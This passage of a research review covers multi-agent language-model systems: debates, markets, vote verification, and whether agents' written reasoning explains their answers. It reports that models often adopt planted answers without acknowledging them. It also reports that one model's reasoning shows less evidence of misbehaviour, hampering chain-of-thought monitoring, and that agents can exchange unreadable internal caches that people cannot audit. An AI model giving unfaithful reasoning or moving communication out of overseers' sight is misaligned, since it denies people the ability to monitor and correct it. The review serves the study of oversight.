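A market shows who moved the answer and by how much, but not why. In the earlier five-agent market, the price fell from 0.90 to 0.60 when B traded. B may have had new evidence, read the same evidence differently or made a mistake, and the trade would look the same in each case. Written comments can explain a trade only if traders are open, and in Galanis's markets they often withheld their facts.

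With the wagering mechanism WALLA, anyone who has the predictions and wagers can recompute the group answer. They can't read the reason for a wager in the model's internal state, but they can test whether large wagers went with correct answers on questions with known answers.

Gho and colleagues claim that their market-making procedure preserves the "interpretability and transparency of intermediate reasoning steps" and promotes verifiable reasoning. The procedure leaves a readable record of every judgment and argument, but they measured only accuracy. They report no test of whether people can follow the exchanges, whether the stated reasons explain the changes in probability, or whether those reasons are true. The trader's arguments are also poor evidence of how it would answer the question, because its only task is to move the probability.

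### What agents say and what they answer

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured how strongly stated disagreement in a debate is associated with changed answers. The study used 50 survey questions about political and social issues. These questions have no right answer, so the results concern changes of opinion rather than accuracy.

Two or three agents first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining their position. They then took turns replying to one another. Each turn came with a friendly instruction (seek common ground), a hostile one (don't agree without a substantive reason) or no instruction about tone. With every reply, the agent privately recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and its current option and position. Qian analyzed the debates in five layers:

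- Layer A: the agreement that the agent recorded.
- Layer B: the agreement that a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found in the text of the reply.
- Layer C: whether the agent's option or position changed at that turn.
- Layer D: how the probabilities behind its answers changed, for two models that give access to them.
- Layer E: whether its last option and position differed from its first.

The table shows results for two-agent debates. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies in which the agent recorded strong agreement.

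| Agents | Friendly | No tone instruction | Hostile | Same option at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94.6% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models, in pairs | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 92.2% |
| Models from three developers, in pairs | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 94.5% |

Tone greatly changed how much agreement the agents stated, but it had little to do with which option they finally chose. Agents kept their first option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, including those from the three-agent debates. The judge model assigned the same level of agreement as the recorded label for 82% to 92% of the replies it read, so the effect of tone was not confined to the labels.

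In two-agent debates, agents changed their option on only 4% to 5% of turns. When they strongly agreed with a message that opposed them, they switched in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of group, but there were only 16 to 20 such cases for each type.

After an opposing message, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the option it already held rose by 3.0 percentage points on average, while the model Inkling's fell by 1.3. But Qwen agreed less strongly with its earlier reasons, and its most likely rating of its own earlier text dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's rating rarely changed.

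Qian also secretly told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. Strong agreement among the agents that received this opposition fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but they changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

Part of this stability may come from the agents having already given an answer. Qwen gave its option an average probability of 46% when it saw only the question, and 93% once the discussion included its own earlier answer. The study used one wording for each tone. It also asked only about opinions, so agents may change their answers more readily on questions of fact. Still, a heated or friendly tone in a transcript is weak evidence that the agents reconsidered or persuaded one another.

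### What moved an agent that did change

On factual questions, agents change their answers more often, but not always because of what they read. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and had each agent answer again under three separate conditions. Agents changed their answers 37.0% of the time when they saw nothing from the others, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning.

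Of the agents that changed their answers after seeing the others' answers, 55% also changed them when they weren't shown any. A transcript records only the debate, so a reader can't tell these agents from those the others persuaded. The rate of spontaneous change varied by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether the reasoning an agent writes after reading the others leads to its new answer. They made agents answer immediately, before writing any reasoning. The table covers only agents that later changed their answer, and shows how often the immediate answer already matched the new one.

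| Model | After reading other agents | After rereading only its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half or more of the changes during debate, the agent already favored its new answer before it wrote a reason. The reasons it read mattered more than the ones it wrote. For Qwen, the other agents' reasoning accounted for 69% of their influence, and their bare answers accounted for the rest. The same message also had a very different effect when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier reply. Anyone who wants to reconstruct a debate should therefore keep the full prompts, including labels and descriptions of the speakers, as well as the replies.

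Batra and colleagues also measured how independent the agents remained on questions where they initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone. Three agents that agree at the end of a long debate therefore give a reader little more than one independent opinion. The experiment used small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

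### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Agents in a vote can't influence one another, but each agent's written reasoning may still misrepresent how it got its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it and wrote a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with the planted answer 4, an analysis of a model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8.

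The written steps affect a model's answer more when the question is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With number errors alone, the rate reached 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. On easy questions, the model mostly got the right answer despite the error. A careful solver would also ignore a planted error, but the model rarely mentioned the error on GSM8K, so a reader could not have seen from its text how it recovered.

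Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions, the classifiers could do this much earlier than a monitor that read only the text. On hard GPQA Diamond questions, the written reasoning tracked the answer more closely. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model often settles on its answer in a single step, well before it stops writing. Ending the reasoning at that step shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

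Even when some steps affect the answer, they are hard to pick out by reading. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each step of the models' solutions to mathematics problems, to measure how each step changed the probability of the final answer. In one solution, two sentences announced a search for a mistake in almost the same words, but only one had an effect, raising that probability from about 52% to 94%. Models that judged the steps by reading them did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed.

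Written reasoning is still useful for finding misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, most frontier reasoning models are fairly easy to monitor, and a monitor that reads their reasoning does much better than one that sees only actions and final answers. But this can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

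### Exchange without text

Some agents exchange information that no person can read. In 2023, Pham and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which an agent sends vectors instead of words. Each vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probability of each token, so it can also convey which other tokens were likely.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of methods that let agents exchange internal values instead of text, refers to a list of more than fifteen. Depending on the method, agents send embeddings, other internal values or a key-value cache, which stores the results of processing a text. One argument for these methods is that a vector can carry more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂V bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000, while an internal vector may contain thousands of numbers. The survey includes ease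 of auditing among its criteria for choosing a method.

*KVMARK* (2026) explains that an agent can receive another agent's cache and continue as if it had produced the contents itself, provided that both share an architecture. A person could notice a sentence inserted into a text message, but not an altered number in a cache. The paper proposes a watermark to detect changes made to the cache in transit, a problem that the related methods it discusses do not solve.

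Researchers can still test whether such a message matters. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, replaced the cache meant for one question with a cache from another. In their first test, only the sender saw a list pairing invented names with invented words, and the receiver had to choose the right name from four. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing. With another question's cache, it scored about 11%, because it often gave that question's answer instead.

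By contrast, swapping caches had little effect on ordinary tests, which the receiver could solve alone. It changed Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge by less than 2.8 points. On a set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The receiver needed a well-formed cache but hardly used what the sender had worked out about the question. A higher score after an exchange therefore doesn't prove that the agents shared useful ideas. Swapping can show whether a message's content mattered, but not what that content was.

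### Whether a transcript helps a judge

A readable record is useful if it helps someone decide whether an answer is right. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. According to Qian's summary, debate beat direct answering when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a transcript helps a judge if nothing is hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the baseline, the judge read the same kind of defense but no argument from a critic.

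The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of their written verdicts.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
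| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. The judges in the last two rows tended to summarize the critic instead, and their critics were no better than they were. With only five pairs, these conditions are hard to separate from general ability. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, and the critic's first statement was enough to produce it. Further rounds of argument did not improve the verdicts.

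A transcript can also strengthen a judge's existing mistake. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false general belief before it judged a debate on a related claim. After it read the debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. The effect depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Gemma-3-4B, a small model given no belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

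Human judges' confidence after reading a debate was a useful sign of their accuracy. They were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, although only 28% of judgments met that threshold.

### Sources, tests and proofs

Outside checks can pick out a correct answer that only one agent gave, which counting votes can't do. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is usually wrong, but there is a 92.2% chance that at least one of them is right. A perfect check would find that correct answer. It would also reject a mistake that all five agents shared, so the user would know that no answer had passed.

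Code tests check an agent's program by running it on set inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. If 60% of programs are correct, and the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones, then 93.4% of the programs that pass are correct. A vote among the passing programs can reduce the remaining risk, unless the agents share a fault that the tests miss. Tests can also contradict the task they are meant to check. Elasky and colleagues found such mismatches in one set of programming problems by reading debates about the solutions.

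Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter because they check every step of a formal proof, so a user doesn't need to trust the agents that wrote it or count how many agree. The user still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Most factual questions have no formal version, so sources remain the usual outside check.

Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) describes a small experiment that combines source checks with a vote. Five small models answered each question as follows:

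1. Each model wrote a search query, received five passages, gave an answer and cited up to three of the passages.
2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each answer with one cited passage at a time and judged whether the passage supported it, contradicted it or didn't say enough.
3. A fixed rule started from the answer with the most votes and switched to another only if a cited passage supported it.

The rule raised accuracy on 1,000 questions from 77.1% with a plain vote to 85.0%. It corrected 91 answers and made 12 correct answers wrong. Part of the gain came from the way it broke ties. Grainulation tested whether the passages mattered by removing them or replacing them with unrelated text, and 76 of the 91 corrections disappeared.

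The rule still failed a safety test that Grainulation had set beforehand. To pass, it could spoil no more than 5% of the vote's right answers on questions where the models gave both right and wrong answers. It spoiled 12 of 376, or 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%. A revised rule, which kept the leading answer whenever a source already supported it, was tested with five other models. It spoiled 3 of 400 right answers, and the true rate was at most about 2.2%. This second test reused the same questions, so it doesn't show how the revised rule would do on new ones.

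Grainulation also used Lean to prove that the original rule can replace a right answer with a wrong one only if a source check supported the wrong one. A person can therefore look for the fault in that check, but the proof doesn't establish whether the source is true. For example, a passage stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia supports the answer "Sydney". The method also relies on Sonnet to read the passages correctly, so users have to trust the sources and one stronger model instead of five models.

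When Sonnet chose among the answers, it was right on 93.9% of the questions that had received both right and wrong answers, compared with 86.5% for the rule, and it cost less. The rule's advantage is that a person can repeat its decisions exactly. Grainulation saved every answer and check, then removed one model at a time and reran the rule on the 702 questions where the models disagreed. All 3,510 reruns took 23 seconds in total and needed no new model calls. The chosen answer changed in 9.4% of them.
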